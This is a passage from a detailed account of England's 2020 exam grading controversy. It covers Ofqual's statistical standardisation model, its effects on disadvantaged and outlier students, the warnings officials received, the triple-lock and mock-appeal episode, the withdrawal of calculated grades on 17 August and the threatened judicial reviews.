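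The schools' own estimates may have been no fairer in this respect. According to Cambridge Assessment, the regulators in England and Wales both claimed afterwards that students' final grades favoured schools with small classes even more than the calculated grades had. If so, the rule explains why independent schools gained more than others under the model, but withdrawing the model did not remove the advantage.

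### Richer and poorer students

Ofqual also checked whether the process had treated poorer students worse. It divided A-level students into three roughly equal groups by the level of child poverty in their neighbourhood, and separately compared those eligible for free school meals with those who weren't.

| Group | A or above, 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | C or above, 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
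| Most deprived third | 21.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Middle third | 25.1% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| Least deprived third | 28.7% | 27.6% | 28.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Eligible for free school meals | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 71.9% |
| Not eligible | 25.3% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 78.3% |

The gap between the most and least deprived thirds of students narrowed from 2019 to 2020, from 7.6 to 7.3 percentage points at A or above and from 7.7 to 6.4 at C or above. Among students with middling GCSE results, the gap at A or above halved. The share of top grades fell slightly among students on free school meals and rose among everyone else, widening that gap by a point. The average GCSE score of students on free school meals had also fallen a little, which may explain some of the change. Ofqual reported finding no evidence that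 the process had introduced bias.

That conclusion holds if bias means a change in the gap between groups. But the model carried each school's past results forward, so if poorer students went to much the same schools as before, their results as a group were almost certain to be much the same too. Ofqual intended only to keep the existing gaps from widening or narrowing.

The tables compare the grades awarded in different years, not the awarded grades with the schools' estimates, so they don't show whether the boards cut poorer students' estimates more often. They also leave out A-level maths, the subject with the most entries, because its syllabus had changed too recently, and the neighbourhood data were missing for about one entry in six. A group's average can also stay the same while its members get the wrong grades. For example, if a strong student at a weak school loses an A that a weaker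 student elsewhere gains, and both live in poor areas, the tables don't change.

### Students the model misjudged

The model was most likely to be wrong about students who were much better than earlier students at their school. In *Exam Results 2020*, an internal government note dated a week after the withdrawal, MacNamara (2020) listed the treatment of these outliers among the problems that destroyed confidence in the grades. According to the note, Cambridge Assessment, which runs three exam boards, had estimated that between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students would lose out, depending on the model used.

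Even 4,000 students is a small number compared with 281,000 lowered grades. But many of the other lowered grades corrected teachers' over-optimistic estimates, and it was impossible to tell which ones. Anyone who understood the model could have predicted the direction of the error in the outliers' grades, and Cambridge Assessment knew who these students were before the results came out.

Students at improving schools had a similar complaint, since the model did not carry an upward trend forward. In Ofqual's own trial, schools' actual GCSE English language results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. A school's results can rise because a year group is unusually good or a better teacher arrives, but the model did not reflect such changes unless they appeared in the students' earlier results. Leaving out these changes also protected students at schools that were getting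 worse.

The model gave some students implausible pairs of grades. Further maths is a separate A level that goes beyond the ordinary maths course, and students usually get a lower grade in it. Among students who took both, the share who did better in further maths rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020, and the share with the same grade in both rose from 26.5% to 39.5%.

The small-class rule was again the likely reason. The boards used statistics alone at 70.9% of schools in maths but at only 17.8% in further maths, where classes are much smaller. A student could therefore have a maths grade based on the school's past results and a further maths grade that came from the teacher. MacNamara cites a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths. She got the example from the Cambridge exam board through a colleague, and doesn't say how many such students there were. Ofqual had noticed the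 overall shift before publication and described it as unsurprising, and it did follow from how the model worked.

### The case for lowering grades

The schools' estimates, which were the alternative to the model, also had serious faults. They would have raised the share of grades at A or above by 12.5 percentage points in a year, when the change between 2018 and 2019 had been one point. The students' earlier results did not suggest such a large rise. Among the students whose results Ofqual analysed by background, the girls' average GCSE score was slightly lower than the previous year's and the boys' was slightly higher.

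Class teachers were nevertheless confident in their grades, rating their confidence at over 80 out of 100 on average in a survey with more than 850 full responses. They may have had good reasons for each grade, but the grades were unrealistically high overall because teachers didn't account for the bad days that some students were bound to have.

The estimates also depended on how each school made them. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff and found that some schools gave teachers the school's past results as a profile to aim for. Others let teachers predict freely, and some of these then changed the grades centrally or asked departments to reconsider. Several class teachers never saw the final list. The inconsistency between schools that Ofqual had feared was therefore real, and it remains just as strong a reason for standardising grades despite what went wrong in August.

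The calculated grades also gave universities a spread of results similar to 2019's. Among students taking three A levels, 3.5% got three As, compared with 3.6% in 2019, and the percentages for other common grade combinations were about as close. Universities had made their offers expecting the usual proportion of applicants to miss the required grades.

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (December 2020) repeated the earlier analysis using students' final grades and added GCSEs. Because no student could finish below the school's estimate, the final share of A-level grades at A or above had to be at least the 37.7% that schools had submitted. In the same issue of *Research Matters*, Tom Benton argues that the inflation can be explained as giving students the benefit of the doubt when there was more uncertainty than usual.

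Students' later results can only partly show who was right. Cambridge Assessment warned in its foreword, written the following spring, that tracing students' progress would take time. Researchers can compare a student's two grades with a later degree result, but a degree depends on much besides what an 18-year-old would have written in an exam. Students whose higher grade got them into a more demanding university also took a different course from the one the lower grade would have led to.

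### Right about a school, wrong about a student

Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave MPs an example that explains why the same grades looked sound to statisticians and unjust to students. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, all of them would reasonably regard themselves as A students. But about 200 would miss the A in a normal year, so the model in effect withheld 200 As.

Suppose schools estimated an A for each of the 1,000 students in the example. If those estimates stand, 800 students get the grade they would have got in the exam. If the model gives out only 800 As, the total is right, but someone has to choose which 200 students miss out. Because the students all have the same chance of an A, no ranking can pick out the ones who would have slipped up on the day. On average, 160 of the 200 students denied an A would have got one in the exam, and 160 of the 800 given an A would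 not. The model therefore gives 680 students the right grade, compared with 800 for the inflated estimates.

Real classes are less uniform than this, and a good ranking would do better than chance. If teachers are far too generous or differ widely between schools, the model may well give more students the right grade than the teachers' estimates do. The example shows only that correcting the total can make more individual grades wrong.

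Ofqual's simpler regression models for A-level biology, which predicted marks mainly from GCSE results and allowed for differences between schools, explained just over half of the variation in students' marks. That is enough to predict the results of a large group well, but not those of each student. To decide individual grades, the calculation relied on teachers' rankings, which Ofqual had not been able to test. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs afterwards that the accuracy it was possible to achieve was "too low to be acceptable to individuals".

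The model could also get a school's overall results right while giving some of its students the wrong grades. Suppose a school would have earned ten Bs in the exams and the model gave it ten Bs, but one went to a student who would have got a C. The school's total would be correct, but the student who should have had that B would get a C and might lose a university place.

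## How the model won official backing before results day

Officials at Ofqual and the DfE described most of the model's weaknesses in writing in March 2020, before the model existed. They expected adjusting teachers' grades with statistics to treat some students unfairly and to be hard to defend in public. They went ahead because ministers and the regulator both wanted grades in line with earlier years, and because each had reason to trust others' judgement that the method was sound.

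### The direction of 31 March 2020

By law, Ofqual must keep the standard of a qualification consistent from year to year and promote public confidence in qualifications. In its evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Ofqual (2025) compared a standard to the height of a hurdle, which the regulator must keep the same even if more students clear it in a good year. If this leads to results that the public dislikes, Ofqual sees its role as explaining the results and why standards matter. Sir Ian Bauckham, who gave the evidence, sat on Ofqual's board in 2020 and is now its chief regulator. He was describing Ofqual's usual duties, but the description helps show why Ofqual prepared in 2020 to explain unpopular grades rather than change them.

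Replacing exams with calculated grades did not fit Ofqual's usual rules. On 25 March, DfE officials told Williamson that he would have to use his power to direct Ofqual to take account of a government policy. According to Oldroyd, they told him this because Sally Collier, then chief regulator, had advised that calculated grades would conflict with Ofqual's legal objectives.

In his letter of 31 March, Williamson said the government's main aim was to let students move on to the next stage of their lives. He asked Ofqual to work with the exam boards on grades based on schools' judgements and other evidence, to standardise them across schools, and to plan exams for dissatisfied students once schools reopened. He also asked it to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile" to previous years.

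That request did the most to shape the model. If schools were much more generous than examiners, Ofqual could not both accept their grades and follow the direction. MacNamara, who was deputy cabinet secretary in 2020, traced much of the later trouble to this conflict. In her note of 24 August, she wrote that the DfE already knew teachers' grades would probably be generous, so bringing them into line with earlier years was bound to leave students feeling unfairly treated. She found it striking that nobody had questioned the priority at the start, when the government was responding more generously to other effects of the pandemic, for example by paying furloughed workers.

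Williamson's direction asked Ofqual for something that Ofqual had itself suggested two weeks earlier. On 16 March, two days before the government cancelled exams, Ofqual had sent the DfE a paper on contingency options. One option was to issue teachers' estimates after using statistics to bring them as close as possible to previous years' results. DfE officials put a similar plan to 10 Downing Street on 19 March, and the prime minister agreed to it that night. The next day the government announced that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years. This sequence let Ofqual defend the approach as government policy and ministers defend it as the regulator's advice.

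Ofqual also had reservations. It thought that, without exams, the public might have more confidence in a "school leaving certificate" with teachers' grades and a short commentary. In the days around the cancellation, Bauckham and another board member, Lesley Davies, warned Collier that moderated grades could not be relied on to decide students' next steps. They wanted universities and colleges to settle places first and the grades to follow later. Ofqual made the same suggestion when it commented on the government's draft announcement on 19 March. No one would then have lost a university place because of a wrong grade in August. The government instead promised grades that students could use to move on that autumn.

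### A regulator that ministers did not control

After the direction, the DfE left the design of the model to Ofqual. Ministers did not formally approve Ofqual's publications or have the final say over them. Nick Gibb, the schools minister, met Ofqual every week, and DfE officials commented on drafts, often at short notice. Officials also sat in on a weekly meeting of Ofqual and the exam boards. The department let Ofqual lead the discussions with teachers because it thought the regulator's credibility depended on doing so. Most of what the DfE heard about the model therefore came from the people building it.

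MacNamara concluded that the DfE had pressed Ofqual about outliers and equality but had not tested the technical side of the model, and she was not sure the department understood it. The DfE lacked the expertise to do so, and Ofqual shared the model and the complete data late, possibly because it was worried about its independence.

Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that all his professional advice on exams came from Ofqual, because the government had moved that expertise out of the department about ten years earlier. He now thinks he should probably have scrapped the model and used schools' grades, but he believes that Collier and the whole Ofqual board would have resigned if he had. Nobody can test that belief, and it is in his interest to hold it. The inquiry's lead counsel reminded him that he had also been driving moderation.

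The accounts also differ on when the department could see the results. Williamson said ministers received the detailed data only on the evening before publication. According to MacNamara, the DfE had the first A-level results on 9 August, four days before students did, with national comparisons to 2019 and to the schools' grades. Both may be right, since national totals don't show what happened to a particular student or school, but the totals were enough to show how many grades the model had lowered.

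### The expert panel

Ofqual set up an External Advisory Group on Exam Grading, with up to twelve members, on 21 March. Up to five came from a standing group that advised Ofqual on standards, including a former head of an exam board and the research director of Cambridge Assessment. The rest came from schools, universities and bodies such as UCAS, the Treasury and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted. DfE officials could attend as observers if Ofqual invited them.

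Oldroyd says the DfE was reassured by Ofqual's account of a model developed independently and openly under the scrutiny of highly credible experts. Williamson also mentioned the panel when explaining why he had believed the system was right. Ofqual's board was confident that the panel and the exam boards gave it enough expertise.

The members were well qualified, but they were not an outside check on the policy. The chair, Mike Cresswell, sat on Ofqual's board. Under its terms of reference, the group considered technical questions about awarding grades in the light of Ofqual's legal objectives and Williamson's direction. It could advise on how best to produce grades similar to earlier years', but not on whether this was the right aim. The department had set that aim itself, and it relied on the group's approval of the method.

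### What the consultation measured

Ofqual opened a public consultation on 15 April and published its main decisions on standardisation on 22 May. Overall, 89% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the aims of statistical standardisation. Only 45% of unions and other groups representing teachers did, although some of the rest of these groups may have been neutral rather than opposed.

Respondents to the consultation were commenting on aims, and it would be hard to object to one such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved. They could not judge the model the boards later used, because Ofqual had not yet chosen it. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, the Department for Education said there had been widespread agreement on the need for moderation, and support for the algorithm Ofqual developed after the consultation. The consultation figures are good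 evidence of agreement on moderation but provide little evidence about support for the algorithm.

Moderation had wide support. Williamson told the inquiry that the head teachers' bodies and every teaching union leader had wanted it, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had chosen it too. Many people saw it as a protection for disadvantaged students. In March, DfE officials were less worried about a statistical model than about teachers underestimating poorer students or those from some ethnic minorities. Ofqual reviewed the research and found mixed evidence of such bias, but it intended standardisation to remove any that existed. Anyone who objected to standardisation in spring 2020 therefore risked appearing to favour a system that was worse for these students.

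In its decisions of 22 May, Ofqual said that a school's past results should count for more than its submitted grades wherever this made the final grades more likely to be right. It also considered strong students at weak schools and students at improving schools, two groups the model would later treat badly. According to MacNamara, Ofqual concluded that it could not correct the model's treatment of them without creating unfairness elsewhere. From then on, officials defended that treatment as a considered decision, which made it harder for later critics to get the question reopened.

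### Warnings from March to May

Williamson received his first warning on 16 March, in a submission from DfE officials setting out his options. They told him that moderation would probably lower teachers' predictions overall, and so might lead to "a high level of challenge". At that stage they recommended holding exams, with moderated predictions as a fallback. Two days later the government adopted the fallback. In their paper to Downing Street on 19 March, officials proposed an appeals process and a chance to sit exams later to deal with the expected complaints.

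Ofqual gave a much fuller warning on 17 March, when it sent the DfE a document called "Moderated teacher estimates". Ofqual expected teachers to be over-generous, but by amounts that would vary between schools in ways it could not account for. Some students would always do much better or worse than their schools expected, so moderation was likely to disadvantage some of them unfairly. Moderating very small groups fairly might be impossible. The system would be difficult to explain, and people might think that Ofqual had ignored teachers' knowledge of their students and "downgraded" them because of other students' results. Ofqual thought this might be difficult to defend publicly.

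The document also raised a problem for the exam boards, which would have to issue many grades with little assurance that they reflected what the students could do. In earlier years, the boards had issued an honorary certificate instead of a grade to students who could not sit any part of an exam. Ofqual's 2020 rules did not allow this.

Nobody in the DfE or Ofqual appears to have disputed these points. Oldroyd says ministers and officials recognised from the start that calculated grades could never be completely fair to everyone. Once they had accepted this, a specific complaint about the model was less likely to surprise them or make them reconsider it.

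In April the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers. Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the society did not accept because it thought the terms would stop them from commenting publicly on the model for years. The advisory group therefore included specialists in educational assessment but not the two statisticians the society had chosen to scrutinise the method. Ofqual had some reason to be careful in April, because a school that knew how the model worked could have changed the grades or rankings it was about to submit. That risk ended once schools had submitted their data in June, so it did not require restrictions lasting years.

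### Jon Coles's objection

Sir Jon Coles was harder to dismiss than most critics because he ran United Learning, a large group of schools, and had been a director general at the DfE. He first wrote to the government in May, according to Schools Week's *‘It’s too late to do anything’*, and later told the inquiry that school leaders' advice seemed to be "going into a black hole". On 24 June he wrote to DfE officials, concerned that the model ignored teachers' grades except in small groups. On 10 July he wrote directly to Williamson, in a letter the inquiry has published as *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (2025).

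The inquiry's lead counsel read out parts of the letter when she questioned Williamson. In it, Coles repeated his objection and disputed Ofqual's reason for ignoring the grades, that statistics are more dependable for large groups. He argued that statistics would not be valid for large groups either. It is easy to calculate a school's expected results, but actual results vary too much for the calculation to be accurate in more than a minority of cases. For example, if a school usually got ten grade 5s at GCSE, that would not show whether a particular student this year deserved a 6.

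The day after Coles sent his letter, the House of Commons Education Committee published a report on calculated grades, *Getting the grades they've earned* (listed in UK Parliament's *The impact of COVID-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, urged Ofqual to publish the standardisation model immediately so that others had time to examine it. At an event on 21 July, Ofqual announced that schools' grades had been higher than expected. MacNamara says Ofqual first published a technical account of the algorithm on 13 August, the day students received their grades. Earlier publication might have let some schools work out their students' results in advance, but it would also have given independent statisticians a month to find the kind of errors they found within days in August.

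Williamson met Coles on 15 July. Coles later told the inquiry that he had warned of serious unfairness to hundreds of thousands of young people. By his account, reported by the education news outlet Tes, Williamson replied that Coles might be right, but that it was "too late now to do anything about it". Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this. He thought it unlikely, because Ofqual was still assuring him that the system was robust. He also remembered the conversation as more general than Coles's detailed evidence suggested.

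MacNamara's note, written less than six weeks after the meeting, shows that Williamson took the complaint seriously, though it does not settle what he said. He later met Ofqual and expressed concern about how many students' grades the model would lower. According to the DfE, Ofqual replied that it could not make the model any more flexible, and the conversation turned to appeals. Williamson acted on the warning, but he took it to the body whose work Coles was criticising and accepted its answer. EdCentral, a site that summarises education news, reports that MacNamara said in her written evidence to the inquiry that the DfE knew as early as July that the grades would be unfair.

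Ofqual and the DfE still reject Coles's analysis. They say he assumed that schools with no incentive to inflate grades would grade accurately and consistently. By 20 July Ofqual had found the schools' grades would inflate results by 13% at A level and 10% at GCSE, and that the increases were implausibly concentrated at particular grade boundaries. Some schools with a normal spread of results in the past had submitted only A*s and As. Coles also wanted some form of moderation, according to the inquiry's counsel, but the DfE argues his proposal would have been unfair to students at schools that had graded realistically.

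This is a good reason not to trust the schools' grades. But it does not answer Coles's other point, that the model could not predict a school's results accurately enough to replace those grades, and the errors in Ofqual's trial on the 2019 results support him. The teachers' grades and the model were both unreliable. Officials became more determined to use the model when they found that teachers had been more generous than expected, but this did not make the model's predictions any better.

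The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet given its view on these accounts. Its Module 8 report, on children and young people, is due in 2027, according to *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule*. For now there is only the evidence of witnesses, many of whom were explaining their own decisions five years later.

### Leaving known errors to appeals

On 31 July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment told DfE officials that his team expected the model to disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 academically strong students. He suggested giving the students' names to universities or UCAS so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The DfE passed the message to Ofqual. Nobody corrected the students' grades before results day, and the two bodies decided to deal with the problem through appeals. MacNamara called this the wrong decision.

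Officials had reasons to leave the grades alone. Any rule for picking out exceptional students would have excluded others who narrowly failed to qualify, and Ofqual had already decided in May that a correction would be unfair to somebody. But a correction would have had little effect on national results, since raising one grade for each of the 4,000 students would have changed fewer than 0.6% of A-level grades. Officials may also have felt short of time, but MacNamara thought they could have corrected many of the model's known faults before results day, and that the government could have moved the day itself.

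Appeals were a poor substitute because they could correct only mistakes in applying the method and wrong data, such as a board using the wrong past results for a school. Williamson had also directed that they should not overturn teachers' judgements of individual students.

Suppose a school's best student in many years had an A* from the teachers and an A from the model. The school could ask the board to check the past results, the GCSE records and the ranking, and the board would find that these and its own calculations were correct. The appeal would fail, even if everyone involved agreed that the student would have got an A* in the exam. An appeal for a student whose teachers had ranked them too low would also fail, because the ranking was a professional judgement and the process was not supposed to overturn those.

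The appeal rules were narrow partly because, without exam scripts, there was little else to examine. If a board moved one student up the ranking, it might have to move a classmate down. Ofqual had written in a document of 17 March that students would have "no obvious mechanism to appeal". It raised concerns again two days later, when the government drafted its announcement, and once more before the government publicly promised appeals on 20 March. Four months later, ministers and officials were relying on that promise to deal with errors they knew about in advance.

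Williamson told the inquiry that he and others had believed a robust appeals system would correct any unfairness. The inquiry's counsel replied that it was deeply unfair to give young people grades from a model with known problems and tell them they could appeal. Williamson accepted that the whole approach had been wrong. He also said students could improve their grades in the autumn exams, which he had insisted on. But in March a senior DfE official, Jacquie Spatcher, had pointed out that the results would probably come too late for students hoping to start university that year. They would have to take a year out, which was one of the delays the government had introduced calculated grades to prevent.

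By early August the DfE and Ofqual no longer expected the original appeal rules to be enough. They expected the grades to attract criticism, so they spent much of the time before results day discussing wider grounds for appeal, including whether a student could rely on a mock exam result.

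## From publication to withdrawal in August 2020

Scotland published its exam results on 4 August, nine days before England. The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), which runs the country's school exams, had also used statistics to adjust teachers' estimates, lowering about 125,000 of them, roughly a quarter. The next day Kate Green, Labour's shadow education secretary, wrote to Williamson. She said the adjustment had reduced results by 15.2% in Scotland's most deprived communities and by 6.9% in its most affluent, and asked what he was doing to prevent the same thing in England.

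Her letter is among the emails between Ofqual and the DfE that Schools Week's John Dickens obtained under freedom of information law. The emails also include a similar comparison for England. At A level, the model had cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the most deprived third of students and by 8.3 points for the least deprived third, a much smaller gap than in Scotland. Ofqual officials did not think this was a meaningful way to analyse the results, but they agreed to publish the figures because the SQA had done so and journalists kept asking.

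### Wider appeals, 4 to 10 August

On the day of the Scottish results, Ofqual's board held an emergency meeting about appeals in England. Members were very concerned that some outliers would get unreliable grades. *Revealed*, Whittaker's account of the board's minutes, reports that they "accepted reluctantly" that they had no defensible way to correct those grades before results day. If a school's estimates clashed with its past results, no one could tell from the data alone whether the 2020 students were different or the past results were too few to be a guide.

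Two days later Ofqual published its appeals guidance. A school could argue that its earlier students were a poor guide to those of 2020, for example because a new head had improved its results, it had begun admitting both boys and girls, or it had suffered a fire. It could also appeal for an unusually strong student whose grade should have fallen outside the school's normal pattern. Ofqual now accepted that a grade could be wrong even if the boards had used the right data and calculated it correctly. But a school could appeal on these grounds only with evidence that its case was exceptional.

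The exam boards wanted the appeals process to stay narrow. They planned to phone schools with anomalous results the day before students received their grades and help those schools appeal. But in an email to the DfE on 6 August they warned that appeals must not undermine "the confidence in and credibility of the model", and asked Williamson not to raise expectations. The department had drafted an article for Williamson saying that talented pupils at schools with poor results "will" particularly benefit from the appeals process, and Ofqual's lawyers had the word changed to "might".

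Meanwhile, the government was preparing to defend the grades. Williamson's advisers, and then Downing Street, asked Ofqual for examples of schools that had submitted implausibly high estimates. Ofqual found a private college where 48.5% of biology students had previously got an A or better, and which had estimated an A or A* for every biology student in 2020. On the evening of 10 August, Ofqual also sent DfE officials a list of every A-level grade that differed from the school's estimate by three grades or more, with figures on how many students had all, some or none of their grades changed. Officials therefore had the national totals and details of the most extreme cases more than two days before students received their grades.

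### The triple lock, 11 and 12 August

On the morning of 11 August, Williamson raised three options with Ofqual to address falling public confidence. Ofqual could award the schools' estimates, allow individual students to appeal, or replace a calculated grade with the student's mock exam result if that was higher. Mocks are practice exams that schools set and mark themselves, and most schools had held theirs before closing for the pandemic. According to Ofqual's *Notes Board Briefing* (2020), he preferred a fast-track process based on mocks that would finish by 7 September.

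The board disliked the idea of appeals based on mock results. Schools had run mocks in different ways, and some students had not tried hard in them or had missed them through illness. Many schools no longer had the scripts. Two teachers had signed off each estimate, but only one had approved each mock result. Teachers had also taken mocks into account when making their estimates, so the board thought no appeal should raise a student's grade above the school's estimate. It proposed instead that, for this year only, students should receive unregulated certificates based on their schools' assessments, and that universities and employers could decide how much weight to give them. Williamson rejected this proposal.

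At 3 pm John Swinney, Scotland's education secretary, withdrew every result that the SQA had lowered and restored the teachers' estimates, according to the timeline in Tes' *Revealed* (2020). Until then, the model's defenders in England could say that all four UK governments were moderating grades. Scotland had now abandoned the policy a week after publishing its results, and English students could ask why they should accept grades that Scotland would have withdrawn.

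Ofqual's board met again at 8.45 pm. The DfE had sent a draft press statement about a "triple lock", under which students could accept the calculated grade, appeal to receive a mock result, or sit an exam in the autumn. Ofqual told the department that it had not consulted on mock results and that its board had not agreed to use them. The department replied that it would go ahead, and that Ofqual could decide what counted as a valid mock. Collier, the chief regulator, told the board that she could not accept a request that contradicted Ofqual's purpose. According to Ofqual's notes, journalists were already reporting the announcement before the meeting ended at 10.45 pm.

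The triple lock weakened the model far more than the 6 August guidance had. Under that guidance, a school had to explain why its students were an exception. Now any student with a better mock could ask for a different grade, and the government said that universities, colleges and employers would value all three kinds of grade equally. Ministers still claimed that the calculated grades were sound, but they were telling students to treat them as one result among several. Board members thought the announcement suggested a "diluted and compromised" standardisation process. They still agreed to try to make it work, partly because they thought even this was better than awarding the schools' estimates.

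By the next afternoon, Ofqual had no data on how often a mock result was higher than the school's estimate, and did not know whether the DfE had assessed the policy's effect on equality, according to Ofqual's notes of 12 August. Its press office was preparing to tell journalists that grades based on mocks could be unfair without further checks, and that using schools' estimates as grades would also be unfair.

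### Results day and the protests, 13 and 14 August

The A-level results came out on the morning of 13 August, with nearly four in ten grades below the school's estimate. Williamson wrote to Ofqual that he was confident the vast majority of students would get the grades they deserved. His formal direction on mock appeals did not reach Ofqual until 5.30 pm, according to its *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020). Students therefore had no procedure for using a mock result throughout results day, although the government had promised that they could use one.

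According to MacNamara, critics first attacked the advantage independent schools had gained from the small-class rule, and then turned to outliers and other seemingly random results. Outsiders could use Ofqual's newly published account of the model to check how it had produced a particular grade. Students and teachers protested and called on the prime minister, Boris Johnson, who described the results as robust, to act. The campaign group Good Law Project reported in *Legal action over A-Level results fiasco* (2020) that it had heard from hundreds of students, some of whom had lost university places, job offers or scholarships.

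Ofqual's board met on the afternoon of 14 August to decide how to carry out Williamson's direction. Few schools had appealed on the existing grounds, but the exam boards expected a large number of appeals based on mocks. Teachers' representatives and others Ofqual had consulted mostly opposed the policy, because not every student had taken a mock. Ofqual's board believed that following the direction would produce "less valid outcomes overall", but that refusing would badly damage confidence in the exam system because the government had already announced the policy.

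It agreed to allow the appeals, with two changes. Students could also use coursework or other non-exam assessments, which helped some of those who had no mock. No appeal could raise a grade above the school's estimate, a limit officials called the "CAG cap".

According to Ofqual's minutes, the appeals would have to be automated because there would be too many for anyone to examine individual cases in detail. A student who objected to a grade from a formula would therefore have had the complaint settled by another simple rule. Ofqual had ignored schools' estimates in larger classes, but the cap now made them the upper limit for correcting the model's grades.

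### The rules published and withdrawn, 15 August

Ofqual published the guidance on Saturday 15 August. Williamson insisted the same day that there would be "no U-turn, no change", according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. Under the guidance, a student whose mock result was above the school's estimate would not receive the mock grade, which contradicted what many students thought Williamson had promised.

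The table shows how four students would have fared under the successive rules, assuming the boards made no mistakes, nothing unusual happened at the school, any mock was valid and the students had no coursework marks to rely on.

| Rule | Calculated C, estimate B, mock A | Calculated C, estimate A, mock B | Calculated C, estimate B, no mock | Calculated B, estimate C, no mock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
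| Appeals guidance of 6 August | C | C | C | B |
| Mock appeals without a cap, as announced on 11 August | A | B | C | B |
| Mock appeals with the cap, as published on 15 August | B | B | C | B |
| Final rule of 17 August | B | A | B | B |

Williamson and his schools minister asked Ofqual to reconsider the cap. Collier agreed to take the request to the board, but she pointed out to Williamson that his own senior advisers had agreed the guidance. At an emergency meeting that began at 8.30 pm, she and Taylor, the chair, advised the board not to change its mind. According to Ofqual's minutes, members declined to reverse the decision but voted to take the guidance off the website while they considered their legal position. Collier disagreed with removing it.

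Ofqual replaced the guidance with a two-sentence notice, *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020), announcing that the board was reviewing the policy. Students had known their grades for three days, and the regulator could no longer tell them how to use a mock result to challenge one. Some board members already thought the schools' estimates might become the final grades, which would make the argument about the cap pointless.

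### Three meetings on Sunday 16 August

The board met at 1 pm and agreed to remove the cap. It also asked Taylor to speak to Williamson again about awarding the schools' estimates, which, according to Ofqual's minutes, it now saw as "becoming the inevitable course".

When Ofqual's board met again at 5 pm, Taylor reported that Williamson did not want to use schools' estimates. Williamson preferred to keep mock appeals and would now accept the cap, which he had asked the board to reconsider the day before. But two of the four exam boards had just written to warn that they might not be able to handle the appeals safely, and that late changes could also put Thursday's GCSE results at risk. Northern Ireland had by then decided to base its GCSE grades on schools' estimates, as Scotland had done for its equivalent qualification.

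Members briefly considered a revised model for the GCSEs, but they had no time to build one and thought it would be unfair to use different rules for GCSEs and A levels. That left two realistic choices, mock appeals or the schools' estimates, and Ofqual's senior staff advised that the estimates were now the fairest option. The board provisionally agreed, but it voted to put the mock guidance back on the website in the meantime and decide on Monday. According to Ofqual's minutes, three members abstained and Collier voted against, because she wanted the board to choose the estimates at once.

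Ofqual's board met again at 9.30 pm rather than waiting until Monday, and in 38 minutes its members agreed that each student should receive the higher of the school's estimate and the calculated grade. Ofqual's legal director, Matthew Humphrey, first asked them whether the gain in public confidence would make up for the harm to standards, and they agreed that it would. He then asked whether this was the best way to meet Ofqual's legal objectives in the circumstances.

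Ofqual's minutes list the factors its board considered, most of which concerned what would happen if it kept the model. The exam boards might not process the mock appeals in time for students to take up university places, and some students would get answers before others. Students without a mock exam would have no comparable route, however broadly Ofqual wrote the rules. The board also considered public opinion, the decisions in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the fact that Williamson and the DfE now recognised that it might choose the estimates and would cooperate if it did.

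The board also noted that mock appeals would damage standards. If many students could raise their grades with mocks, results would rise out of line with earlier years, and the increase would depend on which students had a suitable mock. The triple lock was meant to protect the calculated grades, but it weakened the best reason for keeping them, which was that they held results in line with earlier years.

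None of the factors Ofqual published was evidence that the schools' estimates were more accurate than the model's grades. Ofqual redacted some passages, including legal advice, so its published reasons may be incomplete. On the available evidence, the model lost its authority because nobody could run a credible system for correcting its grades, not because new measurements showed its errors were worse than expected.

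### The reversal, 17 August

Ofqual and Williamson announced the change at about 4 pm on Monday. A former government adviser told Schools Week that Williamson offered to resign and Johnson refused. It was not clear who had made the decision to change the grades. A DfE statement on 19 August implied that Ofqual had, and Robert Halfon, chair of the Commons education committee, questioned Ofqual about this at a hearing in September. Ofqual's board voted for the change, but only after ministers had indicated that they would cooperate.

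Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had spent about 72 hours in "desperate negotiations" with Ofqual, at times waiting six hours for a board meeting to finish. He said it had been incredibly difficult to get the regulator to agree to any changes. His account fits the meetings of 11 August, when the board regarded awarding the schools' estimates as the worst option. It fits 16 August less well, because at 5 pm that day the chief regulator was arguing for the estimates, while Williamson still wanted to keep the model and add appeals based on mock exam results.

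### The legal challenges

By the time of the reversal, at least three sets of challengers had threatened to seek judicial review against Ofqual. In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, not what grade a student deserves. Claimants normally have to send the public body a letter setting out their case before they file a claim, and none of the three got further than that.

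Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a comprehensive school in west London, threatened legal action in support of students whose grades had fallen. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns for the fair use of technology, announced his first legal letter on 12 August, the day before the results, in a press release reproduced in Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020). Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) reports that his solicitors sent a formal letter before claim on 14 August.

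Good Law Project wrote to Ofqual and Williamson over the following weekend on behalf of six students. According to their barristers' summary in Landmark Chambers' *A level results system*, all six had at least one result two or more grades below the school's estimate. One of them, Michael, had estimates of BBB and received EEE. Members of the public pledged £76,741 towards the case, according to Good Law Project's *Justice for A Level Students* (2020). On 17 August a third challenger, the Greater Manchester Combined Authority (2020), which represents the area's councils and elected mayor, wrote to Ofqual contesting both the design of the model and its use.

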